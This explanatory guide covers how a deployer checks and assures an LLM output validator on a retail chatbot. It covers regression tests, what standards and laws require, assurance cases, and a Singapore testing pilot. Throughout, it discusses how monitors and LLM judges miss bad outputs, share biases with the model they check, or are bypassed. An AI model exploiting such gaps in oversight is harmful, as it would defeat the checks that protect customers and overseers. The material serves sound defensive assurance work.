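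Audit reports are useful for choosing a vendor. A SOC 2 report, for example, may show whether the vendor restricts its employees' access to customer data. But even the part on processing integrity concerns the vendor's controls over its own service. The auditor doesn't test whether a model correctly interprets a shop's returns policy.

None of the three can supply the validator's miss rate on the retailer's chatbot, because that rate depends on the retailer's rules, prompt and threshold, and on the mistakes its generator makes. A vendor's figures can be accurate but irrelevant to that rate. For example, Anthropic reports that Fable 5's new classifier blocks one bypass technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how often the model would miss a false promise about a kettle.

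### Changing the validator safely

The retailer needs to know which models it uses and when they retire. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, and OpenAI includes a shutdown date in the model list available through its API. A weekly automatic check of these dates would catch most retirements in time. TecAdmin advises keeping each model's identifier in a single configuration setting, so that a developer can't update one part of the code and forget another.

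The retailer also needs a regression set, a fixed collection of drafts that people have labelled good or bad, stored with everything the validator would read. The labels describe the drafts, so they remain valid when the validator changes. The retailer should keep the set in its own systems, with customers' details removed. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tools and stored prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026, so a deployer that kept its tests only there had to move them while also replacing retiring models.

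The retailer can miss a dangerous change if it compares only totals. Suppose the old version catches 270 of the 300 bad drafts in the set and the new one catches 273. The new version may have caught 18 that the old one missed, but let through 15 that the old one caught. If most of those 15 reveal another customer's personal data, the retailer should reject the new version despite its higher score.

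If the new version does well on the regression set, the retailer can run both versions on live drafts while only the old one decides what customers see. OpenAI recommends comparing outputs, speed and cost on representative requests before switching. People can then label only the drafts on which the two versions disagree, since on all the others both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the versions disagree on 300 of 20,000 drafts:

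| Disagreement | Bad drafts | Good drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new version blocks | 20 | 80 |
| Only the old version blocks | 5 | 195 |

The new version catches 15 more bad drafts and blocks 115 fewer good ones, and one reviewer could make this comparison in about five hours. The comparison can't reveal errors that both versions miss, so the retailer still needs its regular audit of delivered answers. The retailer also has to finish the comparison while the old version is still available.

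If the same model is both generator and validator, the retailer will have to replace both when the vendor retires it. The retailer should change them one at a time where it can. Otherwise, if the number of blocked answers doubles, nobody will know whether the new generator is making more mistakes or the new validator is stricter.

The fallback validator needs regular use and its own threshold, set on the same regression set. Once a recent Bedrock model enters its notice period, AWS may withdraw it from customers who haven't used it for 15 days, so an idle fallback could become unavailable just before the retailer needs it. Running part of the regression set through it each week would keep it active and show whether it still works.

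Finally, one named person should approve each change, and it shouldn't be the developer who wants to release it. The record should include the model's identifier, the prompt, the threshold, the test results and the last date the retailer can go back to the old version. The same person should approve the fallback in advance, because an order like the one for Fable 5 leaves no time for a parallel run.

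## What do standards and laws require of output validation?

Most AI security standards require some check on outputs, but hardly any set a minimum performance level for it. Under many of them, the retailer could use a validator that misses half the bad answers, provided it runs on every answer and somebody keeps the records.

A deployer comparing these standards and laws needs to know whether each one requires a check, whether the check must perform to a stated level, whether anything about it must be independent, and what evidence an assessor will ask for. Most are voluntary, but a large customer can make one binding by writing it into a contract.

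### OWASP's verification standard

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has the most detailed requirements for outputs. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and OWASP intends each requirement to be testable. Chapter C7 covers model behaviour and output control.

Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that serve customers, handle personal data or make consequential decisions. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems. The retailer's chatbot belongs at level 2 because it talks to customers and reads their orders.

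OWASP cut the standard from 14 chapters to 12 before releasing it. *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, a partly Japanese translation of an earlier working draft (AISVS Project, 2025), contains the whole of C7. The chapter kept its number and title, but individual requirements may have changed, so anyone preparing for an audit should check the wording and number of each requirement in version 1.0.

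At level 1 in the draft, the application must reject any output that doesn't match a strict schema and treat all output as untrusted. Classifiers must scan every response for hate, harassment and sexual violence. The system must also redact personal data before display and log each redaction without including the data itself, since it could leak from the log too.

Level 1 also requires an estimate of how reliable each answer is, such as a confidence score or a comparison with retrieved documents. Level 2 requires the application to act on that estimate by blocking the answer or showing a fallback message when the score falls below a defined threshold. The deployer chooses the threshold, so a retailer that set it at 0.05 might never block an answer, even with a score, a fallback message and a log in place.

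Another level 2 requirement is that the system flag confident factual claims the model made without first using a relevant tool. If the chatbot tells a customer that her kettle qualifies for a refund but never looked up her order, the code can flag the answer from the record of the model's actions, without checking whether it is true. The check would miss a mistake caused by the chatbot looking up the order and misreading the date.

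Level 3 in the C7 draft requires a further check by an independent mechanism for answers that the deployer's own policy classes as high-risk or high-impact. Its examples are grounding in trusted sources, fixed rules, fact-checking with a tool, and review by a separately provisioned model. A second call to the generator would hardly qualify as review by a separately provisioned model. Another model from the same vendor might, because "separately provisioned" describes how the deployer obtains the model, not who trained it. The retailer's date rule would also qualify, and would cost less to run than either model. The requirement does not include measuring the second mechanism's conditional miss rate.

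The draft also reserves for level 3 the requirement to trace each sourced claim to a retrieved passage and flag unsupported claims before the user sees them. A retailer could therefore pass level 2 with a general confidence score and no claim-by-claim groundedness check. Because that check is one of the few likely to catch a false promise of a refund, a retailer at level 2 would do well to meet this requirement too.

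Level 2 monitoring includes an alert when the rate of safety violations rises above a threshold. This alert would not detect a validator that stops catching most bad answers. Suppose the retailer's validator, which blocks 2,880 of every 100,000 drafts, deteriorates until it catches 10% of bad answers instead of 90%. Blocks fall to 2,080, so the alert does not trigger, while the number of bad answers delivered rises from 100 to 900. The retailer should set a second alert for unexpected falls. The draft requires logs to include the model version, which would help staff trace the change.

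OWASP maintains a research wiki that lists audit steps, suggested tools, evidence to collect and known gaps for each requirement. It also recommends including the version when citing a requirement, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3", because the numbers can change. Citations to OWASP's better-known list of ten risks also need the edition. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition still includes improper output handling but orders the risks differently, so a contract that cites only "LLM05" may point to the wrong risk.

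Mark Beard, a consultant at the assurance company LRQA, argues that a company's governance documents don't prove that its controls work, and that AISVS can supply the missing technical evidence (Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*). LRQA sells security testing, so it gains if companies agree. Beard is right about the documents, but passing a technical test may not prove that a control works either. A tester can confirm that a classifier reads every response without learning how many bad responses it misses.

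### Controls that an auditor can assess

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix. Under version 1.1, the retailer is an "application provider" because it builds an application on somebody else's model. Control AIS-10 in the alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) requires the retailer to validate, filter, modify or block output "as necessary", in line with its own policies and the law.

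The control sets no performance level, but its instructions to auditors come closer to a test of whether the check works. Auditors should confirm that the company regularly red-teams its system for unsafe outputs and uses the findings to strengthen the check, and that it has defined metrics for unsafe outputs and reviews them. Under a separate control on security metrics, the Alliance suggests measures such as the rate of rejected prompts, but that rate doesn't show what a filter missed.

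The Alliance also requires an independent assessment at least once a year, and further ones after significant changes. A new validator model would be a good reason for another assessment. Only the assessor has to be independent, so an outside auditor could approve a system in which a single model writes and checks every answer. To find out whether the writing and checking fail together, the auditor has to ask for the conditional miss rate.

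The Cloud Security Alliance has a separate version of its guidelines for companies that buy a finished AI service instead of building one. Under this version, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, a company's audit planning should include due diligence on both the application provider and the model provider.

HITRUST, an American certification body whose security assessments are common in healthcare, offers a certificate for the security of AI systems. For this certificate, HITRUST adds up to 44 requirements to one of its ordinary security assessments. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on that assessment.

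A company can seek HITRUST's certificate without training a model. In one of HITRUST's examples, a software firm is eligible because its own software calls OpenAI's GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, to turn online reviews into reports. A job board whose staff paste CVs into a chatbot by hand isn't eligible, because it has an AI process but no AI system of its own.

The software firm could "inherit" some controls from OpenAI, such as the security of the training data, by relying on the vendor's assessment instead of repeating the work. Inheritance makes sense for things only the vendor controls, but not for the retailer's own refund rule.

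HITRUST has separate requirements for encoding and filtering output. For encoding, assessors look at the policy, the procedures, a sample of the system's behaviour, any measurements, and how the company deals with problems. As an example of a measurement, a draft of the requirement gives the percentage of text output that is encoded. This works for encoding because a correct encoder that covers every output has almost done its job. The equivalent percentage would be less useful for a validator, which can check every answer and still miss half of the bad ones.

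HITRUST puts the filtering requirement in its section on data protection and privacy, under the use and disclosure of information. It includes invented statements among the 13 threats it considers, but it designed the certificate around cybersecurity and tells companies they must still address privacy, ethics and transparency.

Several other catalogues mainly require that a mechanism be in place. FINOS's controls for cloud services require a generative model's output to be validated for format, malicious patterns, sensitive data and inappropriate content before it goes any further. The Secure Controls Framework's *AI & Autonomous Technologies Output Filtering* control requires that "mechanisms exist to prevent" an AI system from generating inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal or violent content. No validator stops every false statement, so no company could meet that requirement literally,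 and an auditor is likely to check for the mechanism instead.

The evidence can be equally thin. According to myctrl.tools, which reproduces control catalogues, companies typically provide a screenshot of the detection code, configuration or filtering rules as evidence for one control in AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. A screenshot can prove that the retailer set a threshold of 0.7, but the auditor would need labelled examples to find out which answers get past it.

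### NIST, ISO/IEC and ETSI

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) is a voluntary companion to the agency's general framework for managing AI risk. It suggests using fixed rules or additional machine learning models to filter the same five kinds of content that the Secure Controls Framework lists. Using a vendor's model as a validator would be one way to do this.

NIST also suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and use them to decide whether to deploy a system. For the retailer, this could mean refusing to release a new validator until it catches at least 95% of the test-set replies that reveal another customer's data. NIST leaves the figure to the organisation. It also suggests that the people who run structured feedback exercises shouldn't have helped develop the model they're testing. This makes the testers more independent but doesn't address which vendor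 supplies the validator.

NIST's proposed control overlay for assistants built on language models may eventually be more specific. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), an alternative from MITRE, helps organisations choose among existing NIST controls according to the threats AI adds. It could help the retailer justify adopting output filtering (SI-15), but it is not an official NIST overlay.

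Under the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, an organisation has to define and document measures for the "verification and validation" of an AI system, with criteria for their use. It also has to monitor the system's performance in operation and keep event logs, at least while the system is in use.

In this standard, "validation" means establishing that a system suits its intended use. The retailer could do that by testing its chatbot before launch, without checking each live answer. It could also leave out a listed control if it explained why the control wasn't necessary. The auditors must be impartial, but they assess the management system and don't measure the validator's miss rate.

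ETSI, a European standards body, takes a similar approach in EN 304 223, its baseline security standard for AI models and systems. Companies have to test a system before release, and the standard recommends using independent security testers. Developers should also examine outputs for signs that users could reconstruct private details of the model or its training data, or gain unintended influence over the system. Once the system is running, its operators keep logs and analyse them for unexpected behaviour. A deployer could do all of this without validating answers before they reach customers, so EN 304 223 doesn't clearly require such validation.

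### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's terms can mislead a company that thinks of itself as a deployer. In the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system. The Act would treat the retailer as a "provider", because the retailer puts an AI system into service under its own name.

The Act's strictest design duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who is eligible for public benefits. A chatbot that answers questions about kettles isn't high-risk, but a model the retailer used to assess whether a customer was creditworthy enough to buy a washing machine in instalments normally would be.

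Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system has to identify and address foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider also has to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to its purpose. Before seeing any test results, the retailer would therefore have to decide how many creditworthy customers its system may wrongly reject, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever the system achieved.

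Article 15 requires the system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it measured this, in the instructions for use. The system must also withstand faults and attempts by outsiders to alter its outputs. Backup or fail-safe plans can contribute to robustness, so a provider that uses a validator should decide in advance what happens when the validator is unavailable.

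Neither article requires a second model. But a provider that claims a validator reduces a risk to an acceptable level would struggle to justify that claim without measuring how many bad outputs the validator misses. Most providers of high-risk systems for uses such as credit and recruitment can assess their own compliance without an outside body. They still need technical documentation, test results and logs that a regulator can inspect.

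These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems used in areas such as credit and recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Deployers of high-risk systems have more time, but they need to start collecting labelled examples early to use it well.

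The Omnibus also added a ban to the Act that applies sooner, from 2 December 2026, on AI practices that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. In negotiations, the European Parliament proposed exempting systems with effective safeguards against users creating such images. The final ban appears to follow similar logic, covering general image tools that lack reasonable safeguards as well as "nudifier" apps built for the purpose. It doesn't specify what detection rate would make safeguards reasonable.

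The ban could apply to a company that has no interest in such images. Suppose the retailer adds a feature that shows customers how a new washing machine would look in a photo of their own kitchen. If a person is in the photo, a user might try to have the tool alter her clothes. An output validator can look for nudity in the finished image, but it can't determine from the image whether she consented. The safest rule for this product is to block every sexual or intimate image. The retailer can also rely less on the validator by having ordinary code limit edits to the area where the washing machine will stand.

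The C7 draft describes the safeguards for generated media more concretely. At level 2, the system must block requests for explicit or non-consensual content before the model processes them, refuse to depict real people without confirmed consent, and log attempts to get past the filters. These would be sensible measures for the kitchen feature, but meeting an OWASP requirement wouldn't by itself show that a company had complied with the Act.

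### Auditing a developer

Illinois SB 315 concerns audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These audits examine how a company assesses and controls severe risks across its models, including whether it tests for dangerous capabilities and follows its own safety framework. The retailer doesn't become a frontier developer just by using one's model in its chatbot.

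The two kinds of assurance can therefore give opposite results. A developer might pass its audit in the same month that the retailer's chatbot wrongly promises 1,000 refunds, because those promises don't threaten public safety and come partly from the retailer's own prompt and search software. The retailer could also measure its validator perfectly without learning whether the developer protects its models from theft. A favourable audit is a reason to trust the developer as a supplier, but the retailer is still responsible for assuring the feature.

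### Presence or measured effect

China has gone furthest in setting pass marks. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document for generative AI services offered to the public, required at least 90% of sampled responses to be acceptable. A service also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Without the 5% limit, a service could meet the 95% requirement by refusing everything.

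These marks apply to a whole service on chosen test questions, so they don't directly measure a validator on ordinary traffic. A false-alarm rate of 5% would also be high for the retailer. A national standard followed the 2024 document. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the final version as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts whether the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the competition and rapid model releases in China's AI industry.

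The table compares the texts. The entry for AISVS relies on the working draft for its details.

| Text | Must a check on outputs exist? | Is there a stated level? | What must be independent? | What evidence is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISVS 1.0, chapter C7 | Yes, from level 1 | No, the deployer sets the thresholds | A further check on high-risk answers, at level 3 | Tests of each requirement, and logs |
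| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Yes, "as necessary" | No, the company defines metrics | The yearly assessment | Documents, red-team findings and metrics |
| HITRUST AI security certificate | Yes, encoding and filtering | No | The assessor | Policies, procedures, samples and measurements |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Suggested | The organisation sets its own minimum | Some testers, as a suggestion | Records of tests and reviews |
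| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not specifically | The organisation sets its own criteria | The auditors | Documented criteria, monitoring and event logs |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Testing, but not clearly a live check | No | Security testers, as a recommendation | Test findings and logs |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Not specifically | The provider sets thresholds before testing | An outside body in some cases | Technical documentation, test results and logs |
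| AI Act, ban on intimate imagery | In practice, for tools that could produce it | No | Nothing specific | No set test |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not for AI features | Not for AI features | The developer's auditor | Records of the developer's safety practices |
| TC260-003 | Testing of the whole service | Yes, 90%, 95% and 5% | Nothing, the provider may assess itself | Results on sampled questions |

FINOS, the Secure Controls Framework, HITRUST and most of AISVS mainly call for a control to be in place. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 304 223 require testing and monitoring, which a deployer can apply to its validator but doesn't have to. The AI Controls Matrix's instructions to auditors and NIST's advice on thresholds come closer to calling for measurement of how well a control works. The AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to be tested against a threshold. Under all of these, the organisation sets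 its own target, and only the Chinese document gives numerical targets.

The retailer can make the weaker texts more demanding by putting a number in its own policy, because the AI Controls Matrix refers auditors to the company's policies and ISO/IEC 42001 refers them to the company's documented criteria. Almost any validator complies with a policy that requires only "appropriate filtering". If the policy instead requires 95% confidence that the validator misses fewer than 1% of answers that reveal another customer's data, an auditor can ask for the test and see whether the validator passed.

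## How can an organisation show that its validation works?

A validator can pass its test and still let bad answers reach customers, perhaps because some answers bypass it or because the vendor has replaced the model since the test. To persuade others that its validation works, an organisation has to show that the test result applies to the answers customers receive. It can do this with an assurance case, a written argument with a main claim, the sub-claims that together support it, the evidence for each, and the remaining doubts.

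*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, uses the term "safety case" for an argument of this kind about an AI assistant. It describes existing evaluations of safeguards as a patchwork of evidence that is often hard to connect to real decisions. A deployer with a test report, a log and a vendor's certificate has a similar patchwork. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards, then uses the estimate in a quantitative model of the risk.

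### The AI Security Institute's steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for building such an argument. The institute wrote them for frontier developers whose safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, but a deployer can adapt them.

The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, whom they guard against and what it assumes. For example, the retailer might require that its chatbot never show a customer another customer's data, whether the customer is probing the system or has asked an ordinary question and the search has fetched the wrong record.

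Next, the developer lists its safeguards. The institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop someone with access from making the system behave harmfully, from access safeguards, which keep people out. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. For the retailer, these would be, respectively, the validator, the customer's login and the rule that a new model needs a new test. A case that covered only the validator would miss the risk that a stranger signs in as the customer, in which case every answer about her orders would disclose her information to the stranger.

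The developer then gathers evidence, such as red-team results and tests on existing datasets, and plans regular reassessments because people keep finding new ways round safeguards. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. The institute recommends that third parties gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's evidence. It also sees value in publishing the justification, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. The steps include no pass mark, so the retailer has to choose its own.

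### A case for the retailer's chatbot

Suppose the retailer claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers delivered in any month disclose another customer's data, and supports this with four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer passes through the check | A list of all routes to the user, and a daily match between delivered answers and "allow" verdicts | Nobody may have listed a new route |
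| The check catches disclosures | 300 test answers containing another customer's data, with no misses | Real disclosures may differ from those that staff wrote |
| Failures withhold the answer | Tests in which staff make the validator time out, hit its usage limit or return nonsense | Someone may relax the setting during an outage |
| Changes trigger retesting | A log of changes, each with a test result and an approval | The vendor may change something without notice |

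Reviewers also test the main claim directly by reading a random sample of 3,000 delivered answers. They find no disclosures, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disclosure rate is 1 in 1,000. The sample covers only one month, so the retailer needs the sub-claims to argue that later months will be similar.

For the daily match, the code should compare the exact text the validator approved with the text the customer received. Matching the totals isn't enough, because another program could add an order summary to the answer after the check.

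IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, suggests gathering further evidence with "canary phrases", which are invented markers that testers put into the documents an application can search. The retailer could create a few fictional customers with distinctive names and addresses. If one of those names appeared in an answer to a real customer, code could detect the disclosure without a judge. IMDA advises using such markers sparingly because they can affect how the application behaves.

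IMDA also describes testing a system with and without one of its components. If the retailer's chatbot disclosed nothing on a test set even with the validator switched off, the result would be due to its search permissions or its generator, and the test would provide little evidence about whether the validator works.

Suppose an audit finds disclosures in 0.5% of drafts, and the validator catches 98% of them. About 1 in 10,000 delivered answers then contains a disclosure, which is a tenth of the claimed rate. But there is still about a 26% chance that a sample of 3,000 will contain at least one disclosure. Just one would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 630, and the claim would fail.

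The retailer could then extend the sample to about 4,750 answers and accept one disclosure among them. But with this second chance, a system exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The retailer should therefore decide before anyone reads an answer whether to allow the extension. IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing for the same reason, and documenting the evidence for any later adjustment.

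The claim has two weaknesses even if it is true. First, at 100,000 answers a month, it allows up to 99 disclosures. IMDA recommends "hard gates" for failures that cause severe or irreversible harm, with a threshold of zero on test cases for known risks. The retailer could do the same by fixing and retesting every disclosure it finds, and treating 1 in 1,000 only as a limit on what it may have missed. Second, the claim sets no limit on false alarms, so the retailer should add one. IMDA advises testing whether an application still answers legitimate requests.

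### How the case breaks

Suppose a developer adds a follow-up email and sends the generator's text straight to the mail server, bypassing the validator. If a fifth of all answers now leave by email, then out of every 100,000 answers, the unchecked ones contain about 100 disclosures and the checked ones about 8. The claim is then false, even though the validator is as good as before. Reviewers who sampled only the chat log would miss the emailed disclosures, so they should sample from the last point before each answer reaches the customer.

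A test set that differs from live traffic can hide a weakness affecting one group. IMDA describes a test of a manufacturer's internal chatbot in which safeguards that worked in English could fail in Chinese. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) also suggests that safeguards may be easier to get round in languages with less training data.

If a tenth of the retailer's drafts were in Polish and the validator caught only 20% of the disclosures in them, about 1 in 250 answers to Polish-speaking customers would contain a disclosure. That is four times the limit, but the overall rate would be about 1 in 2,000, so the claim would still be true. A random sample of 3,000 would have a 23% chance of containing no disclosures. The retailer can make the claim separately for each large group of customers, but it would then need a sample of about 3,000 from each group.

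A model update can immediately make the evidence out of date. If a new version of the validator caught 75% of disclosures instead of 98%, about 125 in every 100,000 delivered answers would contain one. The report on the old sample would still show no failures. The case should therefore lapse if the model, prompt or threshold changes.

Having the validator grade the 3,000 answers would not show that it works, because it has already approved them all. With the same prompt, it would approve nearly all of them again, even if 30 contained someone else's address.

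A deployer could make this mistake by accident when using a ready-made test. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to use the foundation's open-source tools to test for data disclosure. The test needs an LLM judge, and the example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the retailer's validator also ran on GPT-4o, the model would in effect be grading its own verdicts.

### What the Singapore pilot found

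The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, ran a pilot in 2025 that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The tests, described in the Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), covered whole applications and not just the models behind them. The applications included a visitor chatbot at Changi Airport, a tool that drafts emails to a bank's wealthy clients, and another that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital.

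Testers used LLM judges for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications (the report gives both figures) and human reviewers for about as many. The foundation concluded that LLM judges are necessary because people can't review outputs at scale, and that the judges need careful prompts, extensive comparison with human judgements and monitoring for "silent failures".

However, the organisers didn't ask to see the test results, so the report contains no miss or false-alarm rates for any judge. It is good evidence of what professional testers do, but not of how often their judges were right. In a guest article in the report, Leigh Bates of PwC warns that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same model family as the application it tests, but adds that PwC hadn't observed this in its own assessments. PwC sells testing based on LLM judges and gives no figures, so the controlled experiments that did find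 such a bias are stronger evidence.

The hospital test shows how testers can rely less on a judge. The application extracts facts from a patient's reports and recommends follow-up care. The testing firm, Softserve, used ordinary code to compare the extracted facts with an expert's version. It also ran the facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline and used ordinary code to compare the result with the application's recommendation.

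The retailer could similarly examine what its search fetched for each answer. Code can check all 100,000 answers to confirm that every customer record in the prompt belongs to the signed-in customer. This would be stronger evidence than a second opinion on the finished text, although another customer's details could still enter the prompt through a product review, for example.

Most of the pilot's tests would have been too small for the retailer's claim. Testers typically used a few hundred cases, and 300 cases with no failures only put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%. IMDA suggests 100 to 200 prompts for a fairly wide topic, which is enough to find common problems but not to rule out rare ones.

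One figure in the pilot report could also mislead a deployer planning a larger test. Safeer Mohiuddin, of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writes that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts, and IMDA repeats this in its guidance. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

### Who should review the case

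The product team knows the system best. It can read the code, the prompts, the logs and the blocked drafts, so it should write the case and list the routes to the user. But it also wants to release the product, and may choose test cases that resemble the problems it has already fixed.

An internal reviewer, such as a security manager who doesn't report to the head of product, can draw the random sample and look for routes the team forgot. She can usually see customer records under the company's existing access rules, and she needs them because she can't tell whether an address in an answer is harmless without knowing whose it is. But she still works for the retailer and may depend on the product team to explain how the system works.

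An outside assessor is more likely to convince a large customer or a regulator, but often has less access to the system. In the pilot, confidentiality, privacy and security rules limited some testers' access to relevant data, system prompts and even the application. Others couldn't trace what happened at each step inside the application. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, about a test for Singapore Airlines, argues that outside testing can reveal blind spots and build users' trust. Resaro sells such tests, but both points are plausible. None of these reviewers can normally inspect the vendor's model, so they have to judge it by its outputs.

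Sharing the sample with an outsider itself creates a privacy problem. Removing all the names and addresses first would also remove the evidence of any disclosure. The retailer could instead replace them with consistent labels, so that the assessor can tell when an answer to customer A contains customer B's address.

Human review can find disclosures that nobody thought to put in a test. For example, a reviewer may notice that the chatbot has told a customer about the surprise present her husband ordered from his own account, even though the answer contains no name or address. But checking 3,000 answers against the account records, at two minutes each, takes 100 hours and costs £2,500 at £25 an hour. In the pilot, many of the tests took the deployer and the tester 50 to 100 hours in total, over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours.

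Reviewers also miss some disclosures. If they notice only 80%, they need to read 3,750 answers and find no disclosures to support the same claim. The internal reviewer can estimate the share they notice by adding about 50 invented answers that contain known disclosures to the sample and counting how many the other reviewers find.

The retailer could sensibly have the internal reviewer run the full sample and the outside assessor reread a few hundred of the answers and challenge the argument. The assessor should choose which answers to reread, because the product team could otherwise supply the easy ones.

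### When to reopen the case

IMDA recommends retesting on a schedule, when users raise problems the tests didn't cover, and after significant changes to the application. The retailer should state in its case, in advance, which events will reopen it and what staff must then repeat.

| Event | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New generator or validator | The rate of disclosures in drafts, or the share the validator catches | The 300 test answers, then a new sample of delivered answers |
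| New permissions | The rate of disclosures in drafts, and the list of routes | The audit of drafts and the search for fictional customers |
| New user group | The similarity between the test set and live traffic | Tests and a sample from that group |
| Shift in the block rate | Unknown until someone investigates | Human labels on recent blocked and delivered answers |

New permissions are easy to overlook because the models stay the same. Suppose the retailer lets its chatbot read delivery notes, which often mention neighbours, and disclosures rise from 0.5% of drafts to 6%. Even if the validator still catches 98% of them, about 1 in 800 answers would contain a disclosure, so the claim would no longer be true.

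The retailer has to decide how big a shift in the block rate matters. If the validator normally blocks 720 of 25,000 drafts a week, chance alone would change that number by more than 80 in only about one week in 400. Real traffic varies more than that, for instance during a sale, so some alerts will have harmless explanations.

An alert on total blocks could still miss the update that cut the share of disclosures caught from 98% to 75%, because weekly blocks would fall by only about 29. The retailer should count each rule's blocks separately. If the disclosure rule usually blocks about 150 drafts a week, the same update would reduce that to about 120, a drop that would be clear within a month.

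The case also needs an expiry date, perhaps a year away, because small changes in customers' questions may never trigger an alert. And the retailer has to decide what the chatbot may do while the case is open. It could keep answering questions about the returns policy but stop reading order records until the new tests are complete. Customers would have to look up their own orders for a few weeks, but the chatbot couldn't reveal one customer's orders to another.
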